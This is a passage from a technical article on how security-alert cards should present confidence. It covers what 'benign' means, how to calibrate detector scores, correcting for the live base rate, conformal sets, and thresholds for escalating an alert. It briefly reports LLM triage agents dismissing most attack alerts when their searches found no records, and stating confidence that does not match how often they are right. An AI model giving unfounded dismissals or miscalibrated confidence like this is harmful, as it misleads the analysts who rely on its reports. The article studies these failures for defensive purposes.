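The meaning of an ATT&CK identifier can also change between versions. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that TA0005 used to mean "Defense Evasion" and now means "Stealth", a narrower tactic. A card that shows an ATT&CK identifier should also give the ATT&CK version.

### Four meanings of "benign"

Analysts and tools use "benign" for quite different situations. Microsoft requires anyone closing an incident in Sentinel, its SIEM, to choose one of five reasons, and the OCSF format has a longer list of verdicts. The table gives the closest Sentinel reason and OCSF verdict for each of four hard cases.

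| Case | Sentinel | OCSF | Clearer wording on a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack: a faulty log record set off the rule | False positive (incorrect data) | False positive | No attack found: faulty record |
| Authorised activity: hired testers probe the network | Benign positive | Test | Authorised penetration test |
| Failed attack: an outsider guesses passwords and none works | True positive | True positive | Attack attempt: no successful sign-in found |
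| Not enough data: the records from the computer are missing | Undetermined | Insufficient data | Undetermined: no endpoint records |

Authorised activity is a benign trigger, but the alert may still be worth having. An explanation on Microsoft's support site gives the example of someone who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. Most SOCs would want an alert for that. Whether such activity is harmless depends on permission. Network traffic does not show permission, and permission can expire, so the card should name the permission and its end date.

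The password guesser did no damage but intended to, and may try again with a better list. Calling the attempt "benign" confuses the outcome with the intent. It can also make later verdicts less accurate, because if analysts file failed attacks and penetration tests under "benign", a classifier trained on their decisions learns to label attack behaviour as benign.

Missing data are the most dangerous case because a wrong "benign" label makes analysts more likely to miss an attack, as in the Microsoft phishing trial. Santillana's results give another reason for suspicion, since a closed-set classifier may output "normal" only because the activity resembled the normal examples more than any listed attack. A card should therefore use "benign" only when there is positive evidence of a legitimate cause. When a detector merely found nothing, "no attack found in the available records" is more accurate.

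### A better label for FIN-207

The word "beaconing" usually implies an infected computer, as in the vendor ExtraHop's glossary entry *C2 Beaconing*, but the detector found only contact on a regular schedule. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) uses the term "ambiguous techniques" for behaviour whose observable traces are not enough to determine intent, and regular contact with an outside address fits that description well.

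A broader ATT&CK label would not solve this. MITRE ATT&CK defines the command-and-control tactic as an adversary trying to communicate with compromised systems. Moving up from a sub-technique to the tactic removes the claim about the method but keeps the claim about the intruder. The evidence for FIN-207 runs out much earlier:

| Claim | Support in the alert | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
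| FIN-207 contacted one outside address every 60 seconds | Flow records show it | Already settled |
| An automated program made the connections | The rhythm makes this likely | Endpoint records that name the program |
| The program is malware | Weak: the rhythm fits malware and ordinary software | Examination of the program and where it came from |
| An intruder controls the workstation | No direct evidence | Commands in the traffic, or actions that no user took |
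| Someone stole data | No direct evidence | Records of which files left the workstation |

Feffer and colleagues recommend looking for context: who is acting, what exactly they do, when and where, and which other suspicious events occur around the same time. An unfamiliar download a minute before the first connection would make malware much more likely. Identical connections from every workstation in the finance department would suggest shared software, although the 3CX attack also came through shared software. Irregular timing would not rule out malware either. ExtraHop notes that the SUNBURST malware waited for long, random periods between contacts.

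The label can be rewritten to match the evidence:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original label | Command-and-control beaconing |
| New label | Regular outbound connections, every 60 seconds; cause not identified |
| Possible causes | Command-and-control malware, or legitimate automated software |

The score of 0.97 should not appear beside the new label, "regular outbound connections". It would look like a 97% probability that the connections are regular, which anyone can confirm by counting them. The score refers to the malware explanation, and because half of the test data was malicious, it is not a usable probability of malware either.

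## Calibrated confidence: what the number means and how it is computed

Converting FIN-207's score of 0.97 into a usable probability of malware requires comparing the detector's scores with the outcomes of the cases that received them. Calibrated confidence is a probability that matches observed outcomes, so about 40 of every 100 cases marked 40% prove real. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) argues that raw scores in most detection systems are not calibrated.

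### What calibration requires

Let *S* be the probability that a detector reports for a case, and let *Y* be 1 if the case is malicious and 0 if it is not. The detector is calibrated if

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that it reports. This is a property of groups of cases. FIN-207 either has malware or does not, and a 40% on its card describes the whole group of cases that receive the same figure. The group can also hide differences. A detector that is overconfident about servers and underconfident about laptops may still be calibrated across the two together.

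*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards of calibration for detectors with several classes. The weaker one, top-class calibration, only requires that the largest probability match the detector's accuracy. The stronger one, full calibration, covers the probabilities of every class. A card that shows a second candidate class needs full calibration.

### Measuring calibration

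To check calibration, an evaluator groups labelled cases by reported probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of its cases that proved malicious. The example below uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, gives every case in a group the same reported probability.

| Reported probability | Cases | Malicious | Observed share | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
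| 30% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 25 |
| 60% | 250 | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 90% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 40 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the first column. The points here all lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, since a calibrated detector's points would lie on it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |reported − observed|

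The ECE here is about 0.07. More than half of that comes from the 9,000 lowest-scoring cases, which few analysts will look at. The 90% group, where half the alerts are false, adds only 0.006. A low ECE can therefore hide the errors that analysts encounter, so a SOC should check the high-scoring groups separately. The ECE also changes with the number and width of the groups.

The Brier score avoids grouping by averaging (*p* − *y*)² over all cases, where *p* is the reported probability that a case is malicious and *y* is 1 if it is malicious and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

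Three ways of marking the same 10,000 cases show why one measure is not enough:

| Marking | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own probabilities | 0.07 | 0.027 |
| 2% for every case | 0 | 0.020 |
| Each group's observed share | 0 | 0.015 |

Of the cases, 200 are malicious, a base rate of 2%, so a detector that always reports 2% is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because it gives FIN-207 the same number as every other machine. Yet it gets a better Brier score than the original detector, because the original is so overconfident. Reporting each group's observed share of malicious cases keeps the original detector's ability to separate cases and removes the overconfidence, but a fair test of the corrected figures would need new cases.

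Real models can also score well on ECE while predicting poorly. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers, including one that always predicted the average. That one ranked best on a measure related to ECE, but most of the others beat it on log-loss, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Santillana found a similar case in security. Kitsune, an established network detector, had an ECE of only 0.037 after calibration but was weak at telling attacks from normal traffic. Its AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case, was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

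### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

Developers usually correct a detector's probabilities without changing the detector. They fit a function that converts each score into a probability, using labelled cases held out from training. They don't use the training cases because a detector normally performs better on those than on new ones.

Two of the common methods are easiest to follow in log odds, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a probability of 50% and 3.48 for 97%.

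Platt scaling stretches and shifts the log odds:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

Developers choose *a* and *b* to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it can work with a fairly small sample, provided the sample contains both attacks and benign cases. It fails when the true relationship does not follow this S-shaped curve, for example when the detector is overconfident at high scores but accurate elsewhere. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the method lowered log-loss by almost 10% on average, but lowered it in only half of the runs.

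Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of attacks falls as the score rises. If three equal groups contain 10%, 30% and 20% attacks, it merges the last two and gives both 25%. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data. If the five highest-scoring cases in a small sample all happen to be attacks, every later case in that range receives 100%. This may explain why isotonic regression improved the Brier score by about 4% on average in the same tests but made log-loss slightly worse, since the log-loss penalty for a wrong 100% has no limit. Merging also gives the same probability to alerts that the detector had ranked differently.

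Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number *T*. With *T* = 2, a reported 97% becomes 85%. The method needs the least data because it estimates only one number, and it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. In Santillana's tests on one collection of network traffic, it roughly halved the ECE, from 0.098 to 0.050. But 50% stays at 50%, so it cannot correct a detector that overstates the risk at every level. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports a noticeable gain on 104 two-class datasets from adding a shift, as Platt scaling does. Temperature scaling also failed in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which tested models of customer churn whose scores clustered near both ends of the scale. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models.

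No calibration method works best in every case. Berta and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments and found that fitting smooth curves generally worked better than sorting scores into bins. Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend two less familiar methods, beta calibration and Venn–Abers predictors, but also found that the strongest models often got worse after any correction, possibly because the cases set aside for calibration were no longer available for training. Developers should therefore compare the corrected and uncorrected probabilities on a separate set of cases before putting either on a card. For a SOC with few confirmed attacks, Platt scaling is probably a safer first choice than isotonic regression.

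### Correcting for the live base rate

At a base rate of 2%, a SOC would have to label 1,000 cases to find about 20 malicious ones, so developers often build test sets with a much larger share of malicious cases. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), for example, tests language models' triage on 50 genuine and 50 false alerts. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even a classifier perfectly calibrated on its original data needs a correction when the base rate changes.

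Suppose the developers calibrated FIN-207's score of 0.97 on their half-malicious test data, so that of every 100 test cases with that score, 97 were malicious and 3 were benign. The test data had one benign case for every malicious one, but live use has 49 benign cases for every malicious one. For the same 97 malicious cases, the SOC should therefore expect 3 × 49 = 147 benign cases with that score. The probability that a live alert with that score is malware is 97 / (97 + 147), or about 40%.

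The same calculation in odds is:

live odds = test odds × (live base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

For FIN-207 this gives 32.3 × (0.02/0.98) / (0.5/0.5) = 0.66, and 0.66 / 1.66 is again 40%. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains. With more than two classes, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) multiplies each class's probability by its live share divided by its test share, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

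Temperature scaling on the test data cannot produce this correction. The log odds have to fall from 3.48 to −0.42, and dividing a positive number by a positive *T* never makes it negative.

The corrected figure is very sensitive to both inputs:

| Calibrated test score | Live base rate 1% | Live base rate 2% | Live base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.97 | 25% | 40% | 63% |
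| 0.99 | 50% | 67% | 84% |

At a base rate of 2%, the two-point difference between scores of 0.97 and 0.99 grows to 27 points. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that an error keeps its size in log odds when the base rate changes, but the corresponding error in probability can grow. To tell 0.97 from 0.99, developers have to know whether three in 100 cases at that score are benign or only one, which takes hundreds of test cases with similar scores.

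The correction also assumes that only the base rate changed, so malicious and benign cases must each receive a given score as often as they did in the test. This assumption, called label shift, is doubtful for FIN-207 because the developers' benign examples may have contained little of the legitimate software that makes such regular connections. If benign activity reaches a score of 0.97 twice as often in live use as in the test, the odds halve and the probability falls from 40% to 25%.

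A SOC with labelled live cases can partly check the label-shift assumption. According to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a different AUC in live use proves the assumption wrong. The check cannot confirm the assumption, because the AUC can stay the same even if the assumption is false.

The live base rate must also be estimated, ideally from a random sample of cases that analysts investigate fully. Some methods estimate it from unlabelled scores instead, but they rely on the same assumption. Santillana tested them on a day of traffic that was 55.5% malicious, and they estimated the malicious share at 4% or less. Much of the malicious traffic came from a kind of attack absent from the training data.

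### How much 30 past alerts can show

A SOC can also look at its own history. Suppose it finds 30 past alerts similar to FIN-207's, with the same detector, a similar score and regular contact with an unfamiliar address, and 12 of them proved to be real attacks. That is 40% too, but 30 alerts are a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying share:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

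Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of alerts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.40 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 25% to 58%. With 120 attacks among 300 alerts, it runs from about 35% to 46%, so ten times the data makes the interval about a third as wide.

The two 40% figures agree, but the history only weakly supports the calculation because the interval also contains the 28% that a test score of 0.95 would have given. The interval excludes the 67% that a score of 0.99 would have given.

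Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formula treats the alerts as independent and attacks often set off several at once. If one intrusion caused eight of the 12 alerts, the SOC has seen at most five separate events. A stricter definition of "similar" alerts makes the history more relevant to FIN-207 but leaves fewer alerts to count.

### Closed alerts and biased labels

The Wilson interval also assumes that the labels are correct. In a SOC, they are often one-sided because analysts investigate the alerts they escalate but may never review those they close, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

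Suppose analysts escalated 16 of the 30 past alerts, confirmed 12 as attacks, and closed the other 14 at triage. The 40% figure (12 of 30) is correct only if all 14 closed alerts were harmless. If two of them were attacks that nobody noticed, the true share is 14 of 30, or 47%. Leaving out the closed alerts would not help, because analysts escalate the alerts that look worst, so the resulting 75% (12 of 16) would not represent all 30.

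A better remedy is to recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If the SOC fully investigates seven of the 14 closed alerts and finds one attack, it can count that attack twice because it sampled half of them, which brings the estimated total to 14 attacks. The sample has to be random because choosing the most suspicious alerts would make the estimate too high. The recheck also needs evidence that the first analyst did not have, or it may repeat that analyst's mistake.

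Language-model agents could make the bias worse. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. The ReAct agent, which chooses each search after seeing the results of the last, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. Part of the gap may be that some attacks are harder to investigate.

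If a SOC used such dismissals as labels, it would mislabel attacks as harmless most often where records are missing. A detector calibrated on those labels would then report low probabilities for poorly monitored machines, such as FIN-207, which has no endpoint records. The detector would still appear well calibrated, because the SOC would be checking its probabilities against the same faulty labels.

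### Drift and attackers who adapt

Calibration can fail even when all the labels are right, because attacks and networks change. Santillana tested several detectors on the CIC-IDS2017 traffic dataset. When the days were mixed at random, so that the training and test data resembled each other, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.001. When the detectors were trained on earlier days and tested on later ones, it rose to between 0.39 and 0.45.

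Recalibration with labels that arrived a day late helped little. On the hardest day it lowered the Brier score from 0.539 to 0.504, while reporting 50% for every case would have scored 0.25. Retraining with the delayed labels worked better for ranking, raising the AUC from 0.56 to as much as 0.84, but the ECE stayed at about 0.55. This was a severe test because the later traffic included port scans, which the detectors had not been trained on. Calibration should suffer less on a network that changes slowly, but a SOC most needs a reliable probability when a new kind of attack appears.

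Attackers can cause such a change on purpose. If they learn that regular contact raises the score, they can make their malware wait for random periods between connections. More attacks then get low scores than the calibration suggests. A larger share of the remaining regular connections comes from legitimate software, so the 40% for FIN-207 becomes too high. The base-rate correction cannot fix this, because the attacks themselves now behave differently.

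### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, applies the usual form of the method to network attacks. With 99 labelled cases and a target of 95%, it works as follows:

1. For each labelled case, compute 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A large result means that the detector found the correct label unlikely.
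2. Sort the results and take the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

With malware at 40% and legitimate software at 60%, FIN-207 would get both labels. Having both labels means the detector cannot rule out either explanation at the chosen level. Li sends a case to an analyst whenever its set is empty or contains more than one label.

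The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 95% of the time, on average over many cases. This guarantee holds for any detector, even one with badly calibrated probabilities, but it requires the labelled cases and the new case to be exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as with random draws from a source that does not change.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to attacks. If 2% of cases are malicious, a method that always returns the set "benign" is right 98% of the time but misses every attack. In Li's measurements, the sets met the target overall, but for some rare kinds of attack they contained the correct label only 48% to 60% of the time. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst of these figures to at least 94%, but made the sets noticeably larger on one of the datasets.

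Changed traffic can also break the guarantee. Li randomly altered features that an attacker can influence, such as packet counts and connection times. On one dataset, sets meant to contain the correct label 95% of the time then did so only 39% of the time. Li restored the 95% target by calibrating on traffic altered in the same way, but the average set then contained 4.2 of the five possible labels, which is almost no help to an analyst. An attacker who could repeatedly query the model's scores still lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

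Li's strongest defence uses only features that the attacker cannot affect. None of 180 attack attempts changed the model's input, but accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 points. This may be a poor trade-off for detecting beaconing, because the detector depends on timing, which the attacker controls.

### Confidence stated by a language model

A language-model agent generates its confidence figure as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it. The figure may still be informative, but the only way to tell how informative is to compare such figures with outcomes.

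In a triage example from Tsegai and colleagues, one agent examined seven successful email logins made from a single internal address within three minutes and called them an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The logins were harmless. A second agent objected that they looked like a mail program reconnecting, and a third overruled the original verdict with a confidence of 0.90. We can tell which number deserved more weight only because we know the outcome, and a single case cannot establish how reliable the first or third agent's confidence is.

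Larger measurements show wide differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state the probability that its answer was correct. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, although the two leading Brier scores were equal to three decimal places. Newer models were not always better. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic and word recall, so the scores do not apply to security alerts, but they show that a SOC cannot infer calibration from a model's accuracy or release date.

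The direction of the error also varies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A correction fitted on easy alerts could therefore make confidence scores for hard alerts even less accurate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

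*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated figure to match this signal greatly reduced calibration error. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a SOC that rents a commercial model normally lacks.

The probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer are another possible source of confidence figures, but they need checking too. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used them to measure GPT-4o's confidence when it extracted facts from 350 reports about attack groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across four kinds of fact. Adding examples to the prompt raised it for all four. Further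 training lowered it for software vulnerabilities, from 0.28 to 0.18, but nearly doubled it for attack campaigns, from 0.25 to 0.48. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result suggests that a change meant to improve an agent's answers can make its confidence figures less reliable.

A SOC can calibrate an agent's stated confidence like any other raw score. It should first check whether the number refers to the probability of an attack or the probability that the verdict is correct. For a verdict of "benign", 0.95 would mean a 95% chance of an attack on the first reading and 5% on the second. The SOC then records the number for each alert, fully investigates a random sample, and fits a correction to the results. Many agents use only a few round numbers, so a table of how often "0.80", "0.90" and "0.95" proved right may be enough. The SOC has to recalibrate after any change of model or prompt.

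Calibration cannot add information that the stated number lacks. If an agent labels every alert "malicious" with 0.95 confidence, whatever the evidence, accurate calibration would replace each 0.95 with the base rate of malicious alerts.

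## How to show confidence so that it supports the decision

An analyst can make a bad decision even when the probability on the card is correct. One who reads that FIN-207 has a 40% chance of malware may conclude that the alert is probably harmless and close it. The way the card displays the probability and what appears next to it both affect that decision.

### Six ways to display 40%

| Format | Example for FIN-207 | Strength | Weakness |
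|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 40% | Easy to compare with a threshold | Does not show what it is a percentage of |
| Frequency | About 40 of 100 alerts like this | Names the group of cases behind the number | Looks like a count even when it is an estimate |
| Range | 25% to 58% | Shows how little data there is | Gives no single number to act on |
| Bar | A bar filled to 40% | Quick to compare down a queue | Looks reassuring when less than half full |
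| Coloured band | Amber | Quickest to read | Hides differences within a band and resembles a severity rating |
| Words | "Unlikely" | Fits into a sentence | Means different numbers to different readers |

An analyst could read "40%" on its own as the chance of malware, the chance that the label is right or the detector's accuracy in testing. A frequency avoids this confusion, but its wording has to match how the number was obtained. "About 40 of 100 alerts like this were real" implies that someone counted them, whereas FIN-207's 40% came from correcting a test score for the live base rate. The card can say "we expect about 40 of 100 alerts like this to be real" and give the SOC's actual count, 12 of 30, separately.

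Bars and colours need a reference point. If a designer divides the scale into equal thirds of green, amber and red, an alert with a 30% chance of malware appears green. A mark at the probability where the SOC starts investigating would make either format much safer.

### The same word, different numbers

Security teams already have standard vocabularies for probability, but the vocabularies conflict. STIX is a common format for exchanging information about threats, and its specification, from the standards body OASIS (2025), converts confidence values from 0 to 100 into five other scales. The US intelligence agencies have their own standard, ICD 203, which ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) A value of 40% gets these labels:

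| Scale | Label for 40% | Range of the label |
|---|---|---|
| STIX, none to high | Med | 30–69% |
| STIX, 0 to 10 | 4 | 35–44% |
| STIX, Admiralty credibility | Possibly true | 40–59% |
| STIX, words of estimative probability | Even chance | 40–59% |
| STIX, "DNI scale" | Roughly even chance | 40–59% |
| ICD 203 | Unlikely | 20–45% |

The last two rows should agree, because the STIX specification names ICD 203 as the source of its "DNI scale". They differ at several points:

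| Term | STIX "DNI scale" | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 0–9% | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 10–19% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–39% | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 40–59% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 60–79% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–89% | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 90–100% | 95–99% |

Converting a percentage to words and back also loses information. STIX converts "Med" to 50, so if a product exports FIN-207's 40% as "Med", it arrives as 50%, and so would a 30% alert. The top Admiralty label, "Confirmed by other sources", covers values from 80 to 100, so a single detector's 90% would get that label even if no other source were involved.

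Readers also interpret probability words in their own ways. In CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an old survey of intelligence analysts and policy staff, both groups put "unlikely" at 20%. If a card followed ICD 203 and called FIN-207's malware "unlikely", a reader could therefore assume half the intended risk. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports an earlier measurement in which the middle half of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies that found broad agreement on most of 52 expressions but not on "possible", though another review it cites considers "possible" consistent enough for a standard scale.

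If a card uses a probability word such as "likely", it should print the number beside it, and the software should take the word from a fixed table. If a language model chooses the word, its own assessment of the alert may affect the choice. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work in which models interpreted probability words differently depending on their prior beliefs about the statement.

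The word "confidence" is ambiguous. When OASIS proposed the STIX confidence field, it defined confidence as how sure the producer is that its data are correct, which is not the chance of an attack. ICD 203 uses "confidence" for how well the evidence supports a judgement and "likelihood" for how probable an event is. It forbids analysts to combine a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence, because a phrase such as "medium confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. A card can avoid the problem by labelling the number "Chance of malware" and describing the evidence on a separate line.

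### When to escalate

No display of the probability settles what to do about it, because the decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is malicious, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (escalating a harmless alert) and C_FN the cost of a miss (closing a real attack). Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple model. Then:

- Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
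- Closing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN.

Escalating is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN. Solving for *p* gives the threshold at which the two are equal:

*p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of an attack. FIN-207, at 40%, is far above it. Among 100 alerts like this one, closing them all would miss 40 attacks, which is as bad as 400 false alarms, while escalating them all would produce only 60 false alarms. The SOC should investigate even though the alert is probably not an attack.

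| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Escalate above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

A range is worth the space on a card when it includes values on both sides of the 9% threshold. The range for FIN-207, based on the SOC's history, was 25% to 58%, all above 9%, so better data would not change the decision. An alert at 12% with a range from 4% to 30% is a closer call. Verbal labels work particularly poorly near the threshold. STIX's "Low" covers 1% to 29% and ICD 203's "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so each label includes both alerts the SOC should escalate and alerts it should close.

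The formula assumes that escalation always uncovers an attack. If investigators find only half of the attacks that reach them, escalation prevents only half the loss, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. The formula also treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed, but it grows as the queue fills up and needless investigations delay useful ones. In the last row of the table, the threshold is below the 2% base rate, which would justify escalating an unscored case. No SOC could escalate every such case. A SOC with more alerts above the threshold than it can handle has to raise the threshold, or start with the alerts where the probability of an attack multiplied by the cost of a miss is highest.

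Each action also needs its own confidence threshold. Investigating FIN-207 takes some analyst time, but disconnecting it could stop someone from paying suppliers. If disconnecting a healthy machine does as much harm as leaving an infected one connected during the investigation, the threshold for disconnecting immediately is 50%. At 40%, the SOC should investigate first.

### Why the card needs both a probability and an action

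An analyst who sees only "40%" has to guess how high the probability must be to justify action, and will naturally guess 50%. Showing a recommended action prevents that mistake, but showing only the recommendation makes a 10% alert and a 90% alert look the same when both call for the same action.

The difference matters once the analyst finds new evidence. Suppose FIN-207 turns out to run approved monitoring software that contacts its server once a minute, and the analyst judges this finding ten times as likely if the alert is harmless as if it is malware. The odds of malware fall from 0.67 to 0.067, a probability of about 6%. This is below the 9% threshold, so the analyst can close the alert. For an alert that started at 90%, the same finding would lower the probability only to 47%, which still calls for an investigation. Both alerts began with the recommendation "escalate", so the analyst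 needs the probability to tell which one the new evidence resolves.

The analyst may also know that the threshold is wrong for a particular machine. For example, a SOC might set one cost ratio for all workstations, although missing an attack on the computer that approves bank transfers would be unusually expensive. If the card shows the threshold, the analyst can see what the recommendation assumes.

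For FIN-207, the entries could be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chance of malware | About 40% |
| Similar past alerts | 12 of 30 were real attacks |
| Recommended action | Escalate for investigation (this SOC escalates above 9%) |

### A simulation with the threshold built in

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, published in January 2026, Chowdhury and Tanvir argue for this combination of calibrated probability and cost-based recommendation. They trained two classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on the UNSW-NB15 collection of network traffic, and compared three screens on its test records. No analysts took part. A fixed rule stood in for the analyst's response to each screen:

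- **Baseline:** the screen shows only the predicted class, and the simulated analyst escalates when the uncalibrated probability is at least 50%.
- **Misaligned:** the screen shows the uncalibrated probability, and the simulated analyst escalates at 70%.
- **Aligned:** the screen shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty category and a recommendation, and the simulated analyst escalates at 9.09%.

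A missed attack cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1.

| Classifier | Screen | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
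| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned screen has by far the lowest cost, but this is almost no evidence about the effect of the screen itself. Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the threshold together with the display, and a lower threshold always means fewer missed attacks. They would have needed a run with uncalibrated probabilities and the 9.09% threshold to isolate the effect of calibration, and a test with people to isolate the effect of the display. The claim that misaligned confidence does worse than the baseline is also false for the random forest, whose total cost fell slightly when confidence was misaligned.

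The uncertainty category had no effect on the results. A safety rule escalates any "high uncertainty" alert even if it is below the 9.09% threshold, but the paper defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every such alert is already above the threshold. The categories would also mislead an analyst, because an alert at 10% counts as "low uncertainty" even though the decision to escalate it is very close.

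A useful comparison is a SOC that escalates everything, which misses no attacks and incurs a cost of 1 for each benign record. The test set has 82,332 records according to UNSW, the university that published it, and *Feasibility of Supervised Machine Learning for Cloud Security* (2018) counts 37,000 of them as benign. Escalating everything would then cost 37,000, less than the 43,256 for logistic regression with the aligned screen, and only the random forest would have been worth using.

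That conclusion depends on which records Chowdhury and Tanvir used, and they do not say how many there were. They describe using the benchmark's official test set, which has 37,000 benign records, but some studies swap the training and test sets, as *Image Classifiers for Network Intrusions* (2021) does. If Chowdhury and Tanvir did the same, their test set had about 56,000 benign records, and escalating everything would do worse than the aligned screen. The error counts fit the swapped sets better. With the official test set, the baseline logistic regression would catch 48% of attacks and wrongly flag 35% of benign records, which is poor for a trained classifier. With the sets swapped, it would catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 23% of benign records.

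A bigger problem for a real SOC is that both parts are more than half malicious. Suppose the aligned random forest had the same error rates on 1,000 live cases, 20 of them attacks. It would wrongly escalate between 315 and 477 of the 980 benign cases, depending on which part was the test set. Closing all 1,000 cases unread would miss 20 attacks, which is only as bad as 200 false escalations if each missed attack counts as 10. The threshold formula is sound, but it needs probabilities that are correct for live use. With a 2% base rate, a live probability of 9% corresponds to about 83% on half-malicious test data, so a SOC that applied the 9% threshold to uncorrected test probabilities would escalate far too many cases.

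Chowdhury and Tanvir have also designed a study in which 40 people, 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, would judge the same alerts on all three screens. It would show whether people follow the recommendation, but not which part of the aligned screen helped, since calibration, the uncertainty category and the recommendation all appear together.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

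Experiments outside security show that displayed confidence influences people, including when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a brief animation. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence over 50 trials and got immediate feedback on every answer.

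| Displayed confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

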